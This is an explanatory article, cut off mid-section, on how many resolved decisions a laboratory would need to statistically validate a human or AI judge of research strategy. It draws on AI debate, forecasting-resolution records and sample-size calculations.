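# Statistical power for validating judgment on strategic decisions that rarely resolve

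## What does it mean to validate a judge of research strategy?

A judge of research strategy is a person or an AI model that rules on which of two research directions an organisation should pursue. Validating such a judge means using the outcomes of past decisions to test whether its rulings are better than guesswork. Weather forecasters can check their forecasts the next day, hundreds of times a year, but choices between research directions can take years to resolve, and some never reach an outcome that both sides accept. If only a handful of decisions have resolved, a judge with a good record on them may have been lucky.

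The problem has become pressing in AI for two reasons. Debate, a proposed method of supervising very capable models, depends on a judge weaker than those models. The leading laboratories also now give their models a large share of research work, which raises the question of when, if ever, a model should help choose the direction of that work.

### How AI debate works

People can train a model by showing it what to do or by judging its attempts. Both methods fail once the task is too hard for a person to assess directly. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a way around this. Two models see the same question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and a judge decides which of them gave more true and useful information. One model's win is the other's loss, so training rewards each for exposing the other's mistakes.

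Their example is a question about where to go on holiday. One debater answers Alaska and the other answers Bali. The judge leans towards Bali because it sounds warmer, until the first debater points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. The second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't have to compare every destination, or even all the merits of these two, because the argument narrows to one point that the judge can check.

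Debate depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If this is true, honesty is the winning strategy, and a weak judge can get reliable answers from debaters who know far more. Irving and his co-authors thought the claim should be tested in each setting. Later experiments have had mixed results, as the survey of earlier work in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) shows.

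The judge in the original proposal is a human, but human time is expensive, so Irving and colleagues suggested training a model to predict the human's ruling and using it to judge most debates. They also expected some people to judge better than others and wanted to give the better judges more weight. To identify them, they suggested comparing each judge with a stronger signal, such as a majority vote of several judges, or using independent tests. A majority vote is a doubtful standard for research strategy because experts in one field can share the same mistaken hunch, so it would be better to compare judges' rulings with outcomes where those exist.

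### A question with an answer key, and one without

Researchers usually test debate on questions whose answers they already know. In a common set-up, the debaters can read a whole short story, the judge cannot, and the question is about the story. The experimenter can therefore score the judge's verdict right away.

Suppose a laboratory must choose whether to devote the next year to interpretability (working out what goes on inside a model) or adversarial training (training a model on inputs designed to make it misbehave). This is a strategic decision, meaning a choice between research directions made before anyone knows which would turn out better. If two debaters argue over it, they can cite past results and point out errors in each other's reasoning, and a judge can check much of that. But eventually the argument reaches a claim such as "these interpretability methods will still work on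 models ten times larger", which nobody can look up.

Irving and colleagues recognised a version of this limit when they wrote that debate is useless for establishing whether a coin landed heads if nobody ever reveals the coin. They also described how debaters could settle the result of a very long simulation by repeatedly halving the disputed stretch until they disagree about a single step, but noted in a footnote that this method works only for deterministic simulations. A research programme is far from deterministic, so even a perfect debate about one would end in a probability.

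The verdict is also hard to score afterwards, because the laboratory usually pursues only one of the two directions and has to guess how the other would have gone. The decision also affects its own result, since the chosen direction gets the money and the best people. And the two camps may disagree about what success would have looked like. A strategic decision resolves only when informed people on both sides accept its outcome as settling the question. That outcome must also arrive within a certain time, called the window, to be useful for choosing or correcting a judge.

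### Who sets the research agenda in 2026

So far, people still make the strategic decisions in research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) claims that the company has, by its own measurements, reached its goal of an automated research intern, a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at OpenAI still set the priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale a system up. When the company sorted its coding agents' output by type of work, high-level planning was a minimal fraction of it. That fraction measures volume and may understate the agents' influence on strategy, because one page of advice can redirect a year of work.

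Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a new index of AI's part in the company's research. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude "leads" 26% of that research as of August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" here means that the model completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises, so someone has already chosen the task. No part of the measured work ran without human involvement.

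The index also relies on AI to evaluate AI work, a weakness that matters for anyone who wants to validate an AI judge. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records, Claude studied how staff carried them out, and a separate Claude model assigned the automation levels, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI systems to evaluate AI work and the lack of a standard method, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

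METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, followed with an outside assessment in November. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models have grown at about 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), that most of the acceleration is due to AI, and that human researchers remain in control, using the models largely as research assistants. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can check little of the assessment.

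Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that humans have an advantage "for now" in research taste, the ability to choose which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach. It considers two possibilities. The cautious one is that models never acquire good taste, and people spend their time on direction while models do the rest. The other is that taste is one more skill that models lack for a while and then pick up. OpenAI is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Whether or not models acquire taste, when experiments are easy to run, choosing among them matters more. A laboratory that already runs a debate system will be tempted to ask it which to choose, and would then need some evidence that its answers are worth following.

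### Three things a validator might want to know

Suppose a laboratory has an AI judge that rules on 40 strategic decisions a year (an illustrative number). For each decision, two debaters argue for one option each, and the judge gives a verdict and a probability that the option it favours will prove better. Some years later, the laboratory reviews the decisions that have resolved by then, which will be fewer than 40 for each year of rulings. It could try to learn three different things from them.

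The least demanding aim is to show that the judge **beats chance**, but the laboratory first has to define chance. If each option is equally likely to prove better, a coin flip is right half the time. But suppose, again for illustration, that the less ambitious option proves better in 70% of resolved decisions. A judge that always picks the less ambitious option would then be right 70% of the time without reading the debate. The sensible benchmark is therefore the best simple rule the laboratory could have followed without the judge.

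One way to validate a judge is to test whether it is right more often than another judge, such as the research director, a different model, or the same model ruling without a debate. A judge can do better than chance and still be worse than the person it would replace. The laboratory can learn which judge is right more often only from decisions on which the two disagree, so it will have little evidence if they mostly agree.

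Anthropic has published a comparison of this kind for much smaller decisions. It took 129 moments from research sessions in which a human researcher had taken a detour, showed various models the work up to that point, and asked each what it would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model's or the human's next step was better. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of the time; by April 2026 the figure was 64%. Anthropic says this is not a like-for-like comparison, because it picked moments at which the human's choice had room for improvement. A second researcher as able as the first would probably also win more than half of these comparisons, because the selected moments were bad ones for the first. The improvement from one model to the next is therefore more informative than the 64% itself. These decisions were also next steps within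 a session, so the session itself could reveal their results.

The laboratory ultimately cares whether the judge's advice improves outcomes, and accuracy alone doesn't establish that. A judge adds nothing if it is right only when the director would have been right anyway, and it may do harm if it is right about thirty minor choices but wrong about the one that absorbed most of the budget. To measure the benefit, the laboratory would have to know what would have happened without the advice. It could draw lots to decide whether to follow the judge's verdict or the director's preference, then compare how the two groups of projects fared. The acceleration that METR measured at Anthropic can't stand in for such a test, because models that write code faster would speed up progress even if nobody asked them for advice on strategy.

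### The statistical vocabulary

Each of these aims requires a test, which can go wrong in two ways, and a measure of how good a judge's rulings or probabilities are. The table sets out the terms, with illustrative figures for the imaginary laboratory.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| False positive | The test credits a judge with a skill it lacks | A judge that guesses has a lucky run, and the laboratory starts to follow it |
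| False negative | The test misses a skill that is really there | A good judge has an unlucky run, and the laboratory drops it |
| Power | The probability that a test detects a skill that is really there | At 80% power, about 80 of 100 equally skilled judges would pass |
| Effect size | How far a judge's skill lies above the benchmark | Right 60% of the time where guessing gives 50%: ten percentage points |
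| Base rate | How often outcomes of a given kind occur | The less ambitious option proves better in 70% of resolved decisions |
| Calibration | Agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies | Of the options to which the judge gave 70%, about 70% prove better |
| Discrimination | The ability to give higher probabilities to what happens than to what does not | The options that proved better had received 65% on average, their rivals 35% |
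| Brier score | The squared gap between a stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0), averaged over questions; lower is better | A probability of 80% scores 0.04 if the option proves better and 0.64 if it does not |

By convention, a test should give a false positive no more than 5% of the time when a judge has no skill, and should have 80% power to detect a skill large enough to matter. The imaginary laboratory adopts both figures. It uses a one-sided test, which checks only whether the judge is better than the benchmark, because it would not hire a worse one.

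Low power makes the laboratory overlook good judges, and it also makes a pass weaker evidence of skill. Suppose, for illustration, that the laboratory tests 100 candidate judges at the 5% significance level, and that ten have real skill while the other 90 are guessing. Four or five of the guessers will pass by luck, whatever the power. At 80% power, eight of the skilled judges also pass, so nearly two in three of the judges that pass are skilled. At 20% power, only two skilled judges pass, and the share falls to less than one in three.

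Calibration and discrimination are easy to confuse, and three more invented judges show the difference. Suppose each option is equally likely to prove better. The first judge gives 50% every time, so it is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination, and its Brier score is 0.25. The second gives 80% to the option it favours and is right in eight cases out of ten, for a score of 0.16. The third favours the same options but gives each of them 99%. It is right just as often as the second, but its Brier score is worse, at about 0.20, because each mistake made with 99% confidence scores nearly 1.

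Stated probabilities also let a judge express low confidence when a debate is confusing or undecidable, which is why *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) had judges use them. It argues that debate remains useful even if some questions stay open, so long as judges avoid being confidently wrong in ways a debater could exploit. That may be good enough for overseeing a model's answers. A laboratory that has to commit next year's budget needs more, because a judge that answers 55% on nearly every strategic decision can be very well calibrated and still be almost no help in choosing.

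## How many usable answers do strategic decisions yield in a few years?

A laboratory whose AI judge rules on 40 strategic decisions a year will have 120 verdicts after three years, but it will be able to score far fewer. Some verdicts rest on claims too vague to mark right or wrong. In other cases nobody has collected the data, the outcome arrives after the three years are up, or the two sides of the decision disagree about what happened. The laboratory usually hasn't tried the option it rejected, so it can't tell which option was better. There is little direct evidence on how many research decisions can be scored, but grantmakers, intelligence analysts and medical researchers have counted comparable losses.

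### Claims too vague to score

Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, tried to find out how accurate forecasts are when they look ten or more years ahead. He was working for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking foundation since renamed Coefficient Giving, which wanted to know how far it could rely on such forecasts. He searched past forecasting exercises and found that he could learn little from them, for seven reasons:

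1. Forecasters often stated their claims too imprecisely for anyone to judge them.
2. Even when a claim was precise, the information needed to check it could be hard to find.
3. Forecasters rarely put a number on their confidence.
4. There was usually no simple baseline, such as a poll or a trend line, to show how hard the forecasts were.
5. Forecasters had weak or unclear incentives to be accurate.
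6. Very few studies had a design that could show why some forecasts were more accurate than others.
7. It was hard to know how closely past exercises resembled the forecasts that his own foundation makes about its grants.

A laboratory can deal with some of these obstacles in advance by requiring its judge to state a probability and by recording what a simple rule, such as always picking the less ambitious option, would choose. Vague wording is harder to fix, as Muehlhauser's examples show.

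| Forecast | Can anyone score it? |
|---|---|
| 1972: carbon dioxide will reach 380 parts per million by 2000 | Yes |
| 1977: the average US car will do 27 to 29 miles per gallon in 2000 | Yes |
| 1967: the US will have about 232 million people aged 14 and over by 2000 | Only with guesswork: two sources disagreed, and one covered people aged 15 and over |
| 1964: reliable weather forecasts will be in use between 1972 and 1988 | No: "reliable" has no stated level of accuracy |
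| 1964: a central data store with wide access will be in use between 1971 and 1991 | No: "wide access" could mean thousands of people or billions |
| 1983: large corporate farms with absentee owners will not be a significant number of farms by 2000 | No: "large" and "significant" have no stated size |

Claims about research strategy are usually vague, like the one about reliable weather forecasts. "Interpretability will prove more useful than adversarial training" does not specify what it should be useful for, or by when. The laboratory could replace it with a narrower claim, such as that by a certain date auditors with interpretability tools will find more planted flaws in test models than auditors without them. Anyone could score that claim, but even if it came true, the laboratory might still not know which direction to fund.

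Open Philanthropy faces the same trade-off. It admitted in 2019 that most of its forecasting questions are imprecise, because the factors that matter most to a grant are nearly impossible, or far too laborious, to state precisely. One solution it described is to name in advance the people who will decide whether a vague claim came true. For example, the forecasting site Metaculus had a question about whether either of two teams would produce fairly convincing evidence for a new kind of nuclear reaction by the end of 2018. Two named people would settle it, and if they disagreed, a panel of three physicists would vote. A laboratory could appoint one respected person from each camp, though it would then partly be testing whether its judge can predict those people's opinions.

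Loose wording leaves many forecasts without a usable answer, even when professionals write them. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) examined reports that 15 Canadian government analysts wrote on the Middle East and Africa between 2005 and 2011. The reports contained 3,881 judgments, of which 2,315 were plain forecasts. The others explained events or applied only if some condition came true. Analysts had attached a number to 1,943 of the forecasts, and outside experts found a clear outcome for 1,562 of those. Dropping another 48 for technical reasons left 1,514 to analyse, about two-thirds of the plain forecasts.

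These analysts had several advantages over a judge of research strategy, including that their managers reviewed each forecast and that none of the forecasts extended much more than a year ahead. Mandel and Barnes also checked whether leaving out the unclear cases had made the record look better than it was. When they counted ambiguous outcomes as partly true, the average Brier score worsened only from 0.074 to 0.090. This is only partly reassuring, because the penalty for a forecast is at most 0.25 when the outcome is scored as half true, but can reach 1 when a confident forecast is plainly wrong.

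A follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (2017), covered 3,622 forecasts that expressed probability in words such as "likely". The researchers had to translate these words into numbers, but they couldn't do so for 1,609 of the forecasts (44%) because the language was too imprecise. A laboratory that has its judge give a numerical probability and a resolution criterion from the start will probably have more usable answers.

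### Missing data and late outcomes

Even a precise prediction can't be scored if nobody collects the data needed to check it. The charity evaluator GiveWell sometimes made predictions about analyses it planned to do itself, but hadn't done them by the time the predictions came due. This was typically because the grant's activities had run late or its researchers hadn't thought carefully about the timing. A research laboratory could easily do the same, for example by predicting a result on an evaluation it later stops running.

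When Open Philanthropy's staff recommend a grant, they can add predictions to the write-up, each with a probability and a date. The foundation began recording numerical forecasts in early 2016, according to its *Internal Forecasts*. By March 2022 it had 2,850, and it published a full count of what had become of them in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022).

| Status in March 2022 | Predictions |
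|---|---|
| Scored true or false | 743 |
| Reviewed but not assessed | 115 |
| Due but not yet scored | 487 |
| Not yet due | 1,448 |
| No end date | 57 |

After six years, just over a quarter of the predictions had produced a usable answer. The share should rise, because about three-quarters of the predictions were for less than three years ahead, so many of those not yet due must have been made recently. But a laboratory that uses a judge continuously will always have some verdicts awaiting answers. It will wait longest for answers on the newest verdicts, which come from its current judge.

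Prieto gives several reasons why staff left 115 predictions unassessed, though he has no data on which was most common. Some had vague criteria, and others would have taken too much effort to check. Some depended on a condition that was never met or a grant that never went ahead. The 57 predictions without an end date have a different problem, because staff can mark them true if the event happens but can never mark them false.

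Open-ended predictions like these can distort a record as well as shorten it. Suppose a judge backs 20 ambitious projects, of which ten succeed and ten fail. The laboratory notices all ten successes but formally gives up on only four of the failures within the window. The judge then appears to have been right in ten cases out of 14, or 71%, when the true figure is 50%. Prieto warns of a related problem at Open Philanthropy, where many overdue predictions belong to active grants that the foundation may renew, which are unlikely to be a random sample.

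People can raise the resolution rate by writing questions that are designed to resolve. In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned forecasts on AI progress from Metaculus, with horizons from six months to more than six years. Prieto (2023) reports in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* that 69 of the 111 questions (62%) had resolved unambiguously by June 2023. In another tournament, 38 of 172 questions had resolved by mid-2025. The Metaculus questions covered benchmark scores, computing power, numbers of papers and economic indicators, and none of the answers would settle whether a laboratory had chosen the right direction.

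In biomedicine, promising ideas can go without an answer for decades. Contopoulos-Ioannidis, Ntzani and Ioannidis (2003), in *Translation of highly promising basic science research into clinical applications*, found 101 articles from 1979 to 1983, in six major basic-science journals, that clearly promised a new way to treat or prevent disease. By October 2002, only 27 of the technologies had reached a published randomised trial, which left the other 74 promises largely unresolved. A technology that hadn't led to a published human study within 10 to 12 years was unlikely to lead to one later.

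Money may have had as much to do with this as scientific merit. When an industry scientist co-wrote the original article, the technology moved to human testing about eight times faster (95% confidence interval 3 to 19). In *Materializing research promises*, Ioannidis suggests that companies mostly develop work they have been involved in from the start. They may also have joined the more promising projects, and the data can't separate the two explanations. AI experiments are much quicker than clinical trials, so the delays should be shorter. But a laboratory's best-funded direction will still tend to produce answers first, whether or not it was the best choice.

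### Disputed outcomes

The score for the 101 biomedical articles also depends heavily on the test of success, and a supporter of basic research could choose a more lenient test than a sceptic would. By 2002, 19 of the technologies had at least one favourable randomised trial, five had a licence for clinical use, and one was in extensive use.

The choice of deadline causes similar arguments. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* looks at 40 breakthroughs predicted by the magazine *MIT Technology Review*, of which only four had passed $10 billion in sales. It considers the objection that 10 to 15 years is too short a time to judge a new technology, but points out that a forecast becomes less useful as its timeframe stretches past ten years. A laboratory faces the same tradeoff, because allowing more time makes the outcome clearer but may push it outside the window.

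Informed people can disagree about whether a prediction came true even when the criterion and deadline are fixed. In a 1967 book, the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published 100 technology predictions for the year 2000. A researcher named Albright later asked eight experts to rate them on a five-point scale from 1 (a remarkable success) through 3 (not yet happened) to 5 (the worst rating). *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reports that the experts differed greatly on how many predictions had come true. They agreed most on clear predictions, such as satellite broadcasts direct to homes, and least on ambiguous ones, such as new techniques for keeping fit.

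Albright counted a prediction as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower, and about 45% of predictions passed. But a prediction can pass even when experts disagree about it. If five experts rate it 1 and three rate it 3, the average is 1.75, although three of the eight think it hasn't happened. A strategic decision with the same split would not count as resolved, because some of the informed people on one side would reject the outcome.

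Scorers agree more easily when they are outsiders and the forecasts are about dated events. Two experts who scored the same 50 forecasts for Mandel and Barnes agreed on 90% of them. At Open Philanthropy, the person who made a prediction usually scores it too, and Prieto acknowledges that staff may unintentionally score ambiguous cases in their own favour. The risk of bias would be greater in a laboratory, where the people who know most about a research direction often depend on it for their jobs.

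### The option nobody tried

The laboratory may be unable to score a verdict even if the verdict was clear, its outcome arrived on time, and everyone agrees what the outcome was. Let Y_A be what the laboratory would achieve by pursuing option A, and Y_B what it would achieve by pursuing option B with the same money and people. The verdict "A is better than B" is right if Y_A is greater than Y_B. Once the laboratory commits to A, it can observe Y_A but can only guess at Y_B.

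A's success doesn't show that the judge chose well. Suppose A and B each have a 60% chance of success, independently of the other. If the judge picks A and it succeeds, there is still a 60% chance that B would have succeeded too. Over many such decisions, the judge's picks will succeed 60% of the time, but so would picks made by tossing a coin. A laboratory that counts successes among the projects it funded therefore measures how promising its candidate projects are, not whether its judge can choose between them.

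Open Philanthropy's predictions avoid this difficulty because they concern only the grant in question. For instance, staff predict that a grantee will have employees in two more European countries by a certain date, or that the foundation will want to renew the grant. None of the examples Prieto lists compares a grant with one the foundation turned down. Mandel and Barnes likewise left out the 15% of judgments that took the form "if X happens, then Y is likely". A verdict on research strategy combines two such judgments, one about what will follow if the laboratory chooses A and one about what will follow if it chooses B. The laboratory can check only one of them unless it pursues both options.

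A laboratory that chose option A over option B can sometimes learn enough about B to judge whether it chose well. If A produces nothing of value, B could hardly have done worse. If another laboratory pursues B, its results are a guide, but that laboratory may have better staff or more computing power, and those who lose the argument will point to these differences. The first laboratory could also try both options on a small scale, but this is a poor guide to directions that only pay off after years of investment.

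Drug research records also don't show how rejected options would have turned out. *Evolution and Translation of Research Findings* (Ioannidis, 2006) describes a study of 1,026 stroke treatments tested in animals. The treatments that advanced to human testing had reduced the area of damaged tissue in animals about as much as those that didn't. Ioannidis concludes that rational principles did not seem to guide the selection. Without patient results for the abandoned treatments, nobody can say how much better a different selection would have been.

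Random choices are easier to learn from than choices based on apparent merit. If researchers had drawn lots to decide which of the 1,026 treatments to test in humans, the results from that random sample would have shown roughly what to expect from the rest. A laboratory that follows its judge gets no such sample, because it tries only the options that looked better at the time.

### Bets that share an assumption

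The decisions that do resolve may provide less evidence about a judge than the same number of independent decisions would. Suppose a laboratory makes five decisions in which one option succeeds only if larger models keep getting more capable. For example, it has to decide whether to design safety tests for today's models or for much larger ones, and whether to hire people to inspect models by hand or to automate the inspection. A judge that expects the trend to continue will favour the option that depends on it in all five cases. If the trend does continue, all five verdicts will be correct because of a single correct prediction.

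Statisticians allow for this with the effective sample size, the number of independent observations that would carry as much information as a set of correlated ones:

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of resolved decisions, and m is the number of decisions in each group that share an assumption. The correlation ρ (rho) measures how strongly the verdicts in a group tend to be right or wrong together. The formula assumes that all groups are the same size, that ρ is the same for every pair of verdicts within a group, and that the groups are independent.

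The formula comes from the variance of an average. Each verdict scores 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and the variance of one score is σ². The average of n independent scores has a variance of σ²/n. In a group of m scores with a correlation of ρ between each pair, each score is paired with m − 1 others. These pairs add m(m − 1)ρσ² to the variance of the group's total, bringing it to mσ²(1 + (m − 1)ρ). There are n/m independent groups, so the average of all n scores has a variance of σ²(1 + (m − 1)ρ)/n. The average of n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent scores would have the same variance.

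The effective sample size equals the number of decisions if ρ is 0 and the number of groups if ρ is 1. Between these extremes, each decision added to the same groups increases the effective sample size by less, and it can never exceed the number of groups divided by ρ. With three groups and a ρ of 0.3, it stays below 10 even if the laboratory resolves hundreds of decisions.

A correlation of 0.3 doesn't require extreme dependence. Suppose a shared assumption is as likely to hold as to fail, and each verdict that depends on it is right 77% of the time if it holds and 23% of the time if it fails. If nothing else links the verdicts, the correlation between any two of them is about 0.29.

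The correlation also depends on the judge's leanings. If the judge backs the option that depends on scaling in three cases and opposes that option in two, continued scaling will tend to make three verdicts right and two wrong, so the five will not all succeed or fail together. The formula gives the fewest usable answers for a judge that applies one strong belief everywhere, because a single fact about the world can make its record perfect or terrible.

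Forecasters' errors on the Metaculus questions about AI progress may have been correlated. They underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of relevant papers, so their errors tended to run in the same direction within a category. Prieto did not estimate a correlation, and he cautions that nobody else had thoroughly vetted his results. As an illustration, if the 69 resolved questions had formed four equal groups with ρ = 0.3, they would have provided about as much information as 12 independent questions.

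Grant predictions also come in groups, with three to eight in each Open Philanthropy write-up. If a grantee fails to hire a director, several predictions about that grant could fail at once. With five predictions per grant and the same illustrative correlation, the foundation's 743 scored predictions would provide about as much information as 338 independent ones. That is still plenty for judging the foundation as a whole, but the same proportional loss would leave a laboratory that has 15 resolved decisions with too few.

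### When a new model replaces the judge

A judge's record is most useful if the laboratory still uses that judge, but leading models change within months. In Anthropic's comparison of next research steps, the best model from April 2026 clearly outperformed the best from November 2025.

Suppose a laboratory replaces its judge every six months, and a strategic decision takes at least two years to resolve. After three years, the laboratory can score only the verdicts from the first year, which came from the first two of its six judges. The current judge has no scored verdicts. The debaters will have changed too, so even the earlier judges might perform differently against the arguments that newer models make.

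The laboratory could keep the old judge until enough of its verdicts resolve, but a weaker model would then be judging debates between stronger ones. The laboratory could also backtest the new judge by running it on the old debates, but this works only if the new judge didn't learn the outcomes in training.

An old record still has some value if successive judges resemble each other. Suppose, again for illustration, that one judge's true accuracy typically differs from the next's by ten percentage points. The standard error of 25 independent verdicts near 50% accuracy is also ten points, so even if the laboratory knew the old judge's accuracy exactly, it could estimate the new judge's no more precisely than from 25 such verdicts. A short record loses proportionally less. If the old judge's record is worth seven independent verdicts, it is worth between five and six for judging its successor,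 because most of the uncertainty already came from the shortness of the record.

### From 120 decisions to about seven

These losses compound. The table applies the main ones to the 120 decisions but leaves out the replacement of the judge. All its figures are illustrative.

| Stage | Assumption | Number left |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts over three years | 40 a year | 120 |
| Scorable | Half have a clear criterion and some way to learn about the rejected option | 60 |
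| Resolved within the window | A quarter of the scorable decisions | 15 |
| Effective sample size | Three groups of five, with ρ = 0.3: 15 / (1 + 4 × 0.3) | 6.8 |

The assumption that half are scorable is probably generous. Researchers could code 56% of the intelligence forecasts that used words for probabilities, and Mandel and Barnes could use about two-thirds of the plain forecasts in their own study. Neither study required knowing what would have happened under a different choice. If half the laboratory's decisions had a clear criterion, but the laboratory could learn about the rejected option in only a third of those, 20 would be scorable and five would resolve. A single group of five provides about as much information as 2.3 independent observations.

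The assumption that a quarter resolve within three years is harder to check. Open Philanthropy had scored 26% of its predictions after six years, but vague wording and slow scoring also lowered that figure. If the laboratory's scorable decisions resolved at the 62% rate of the Metaculus questions, it would have 37 answers instead of 15. But those questions were about public indicators, and they had somewhat longer than three years to resolve.

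With effort and luck, a laboratory could raise its effective sample size to about 20, for example if three-quarters of its decisions were scorable, half of those resolved in time, and the resulting 45 fell into nine groups of five. The effective sample size could be lower if all its decisions depended on one belief about scaling, since 15 decisions in a single group give about as much information as three independent ones.

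Clearer criteria help less than they seem to if the decisions still rest on the same assumptions. If the laboratory wrote a good criterion for all 120 decisions and found a way to learn about every rejected option, the number that resolve would double from 15 to 30. But if those 30 rested on the same three assumptions, the effective sample size would rise only from 6.8 to 8.1. Just five more resolved decisions on top of the original 15, resting on a fourth, unrelated assumption, would raise it to 9.1.

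## How many right-or-wrong verdicts separate skill from luck?

If a laboratory has the equivalent of seven independent verdicts, a judge that tosses a coin will get at least five right 23% of the time. A score of five is therefore too low to rule out luck. The laboratory needs either a higher score or more verdicts, and it can calculate how many verdicts it needs before it collects any.

### The sample size for one judge

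Suppose the two options in each decision are equally likely to prove better, so a guesser is right half the time. Let p be a skilled judge's true accuracy and n the number of independent decisions that resolve. The share of those decisions that the judge gets right has a mean of p and a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n), and it is approximately normally distributed if n is fairly large.

The laboratory first sets a pass mark that a guesser will reach only 5% of the time. A normal variable exceeds its mean by more than 1.645 standard deviations 5% of the time, and a guesser's standard deviation is 0.5/√n:

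pass mark = 0.5 + 1.645 × 0.5/√n

The skilled judge has to reach this mark 80% of the time. A normal variable is above a point 0.842 standard deviations below its mean 80% of the time, so that point should fall exactly on the pass mark:

p − 0.842 × √(p(1 − p)/n) = 0.5 + 1.645 × 0.5/√n

Multiplying by √n and rearranging gives:

√n = (0.8225 + 0.842 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5)

For a judge that is right 70% of the time, the numerator is 0.8225 + 0.386, or about 1.21. Dividing by 0.2 gives 6.04, and squaring that gives 36.5, so the laboratory needs 37 decisions.

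| True accuracy of the judge | Independent decisions needed |
|---|---|
| 55% | 617 |
| 60% | 153 |
| 70% | 37 |
| 80% | 15 |

Halving the gap in accuracy between the judge and a guesser roughly quadruples the number of decisions needed, because the formula divides by the square of that gap. A laboratory that gets seven effective observations every three years would need about 16 years to validate a judge who is right 70% of the time, and about 65 years to validate one who is right 60% of the time.

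These numbers are also based on an easy benchmark. If the benchmark is the simple rule from the earlier example, which is right 70% of the time, the laboratory needs 119 decisions instead of 15 to show that a judge with 80% accuracy beats it.

### What a short record can show

The normal approximation underestimates how many decisions are needed when samples are small, because a judge can't get a fraction of a verdict right. With 15 decisions, a guesser gets 11 or more right 5.9% of the time, which is just over the limit, so the pass mark has to be 12, which a guesser reaches only 1.8% of the time. A judge who is right 80% of the time then passes 65% of the time instead of the intended 80%. By exact calculation, the test needs 18 decisions to give that judge at least an 80% chance of passing.

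The table gives exact pass rates for several sample sizes, including the 20 effective observations that a laboratory might obtain with effort and luck.

| Independent decisions | Right verdicts needed to pass | Guesser passes | 60% judge passes | 70% judge passes | 80% judge passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 7 | 0.8% | 3% | 8% | 21% |
| 10 | 9 | 1.1% | 5% | 15% | 38% |
| 15 | 12 | 1.8% | 9% | 30% | 65% |
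| 20 | 15 | 2.1% | 13% | 42% | 80% |
| 37 | 24 | 4.9% | 33% | 81% | 99% |

With seven decisions, a judge passes only with a perfect record. A judge that is right 70% of the time has an 8% chance of achieving one, and even a judge that is right 90% of the time would fail more often than it passed. Failing a test this small is therefore almost no evidence that a judge lacks skill.

The laboratory learns something from a pass, but not how good the judge is. A judge who gets 12 out of 15 right could plausibly have a true accuracy of only 56%, the lower end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval.

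The laboratory could also relax the 5% rule. If it let judges pass with six right out of seven, guessers would pass 6.25% of the time and 70% judges 33% of the time. A pass mark of five would let through 65% of the 70% judges and 23% of the guessers. That might be reasonable for drawing up a shortlist for further testing, but it would be a poor basis for handing over the research budget.

### When two judges rule on the same decisions

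A laboratory with a research director wants to know whether the AI judge is better than the director. Suppose the director is right 60% of the time and the AI judge 70%, and that both rule on the same decisions.

When the two agree, they are either both right or both wrong, so the outcome doesn't change the difference between their scores. When they disagree about a choice between two options, exactly one of them is right. The laboratory can therefore ignore every decision on which they agree and use McNemar's test to check whether the AI judge is right in more than half of the disagreements.

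The number of decisions needed depends on how often the AI judge and the director disagree. If their errors are independent, the AI judge alone is right in 0.7 × 0.4 = 28% of decisions, and the director alone is right in 0.6 × 0.3 = 18%. They therefore disagree on 46% of decisions, and the AI judge is right in 61% of those disagreements (28 out of 46). Putting 61% into the sample-size formula gives 129 disagreements, which requires about 280 decisions.

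Now suppose they have read the same papers and share most of their hunches, so they disagree on only 14% of decisions. Given the ten-point gap in accuracy, the AI judge alone is right on 12% of decisions and the director alone on 2%. The AI judge is therefore right in 86% of the disagreements, and the formula requires only ten disagreements, or roughly 70 decisions. An exact test requires 11, or nearly 80 decisions.

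When the two judges make many of the same mistakes, few of their disagreements favor the director, so the AI judge's ten-point lead in accuracy is easier to detect. The same lead is harder to see when their errors are independent, because most of the disagreements cancel out. If the judges were so similar that their accuracy differed by only one or two points, the laboratory would again need a very large sample.

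The laboratory can also save effort by running both judges on all 120 decisions and investigating which option was better only where the judges disagree. At a disagreement rate of 14%, that would be about 17 decisions. But if only one in eight resolved, as in the earlier illustration, the laboratory would have about two answers after three years.

The same method applies to a simple rule, such as always choosing the less ambitious option. If a judge agrees with the rule in nine cases out of ten, only the remaining cases can show whether the judge does better than the rule.

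### Bets that rarely pay off

A laboratory might use a judge to pick the few long-shot research directions that will produce a breakthrough. Most of the picks will fail even if the judge is skilled, so the laboratory should compare the judge's hit rate with the base rate of breakthroughs among similar projects.

The sample-size formula works for any base rate p₀ if the guesser's 0.5 is replaced throughout:

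√n = (1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − p₀)

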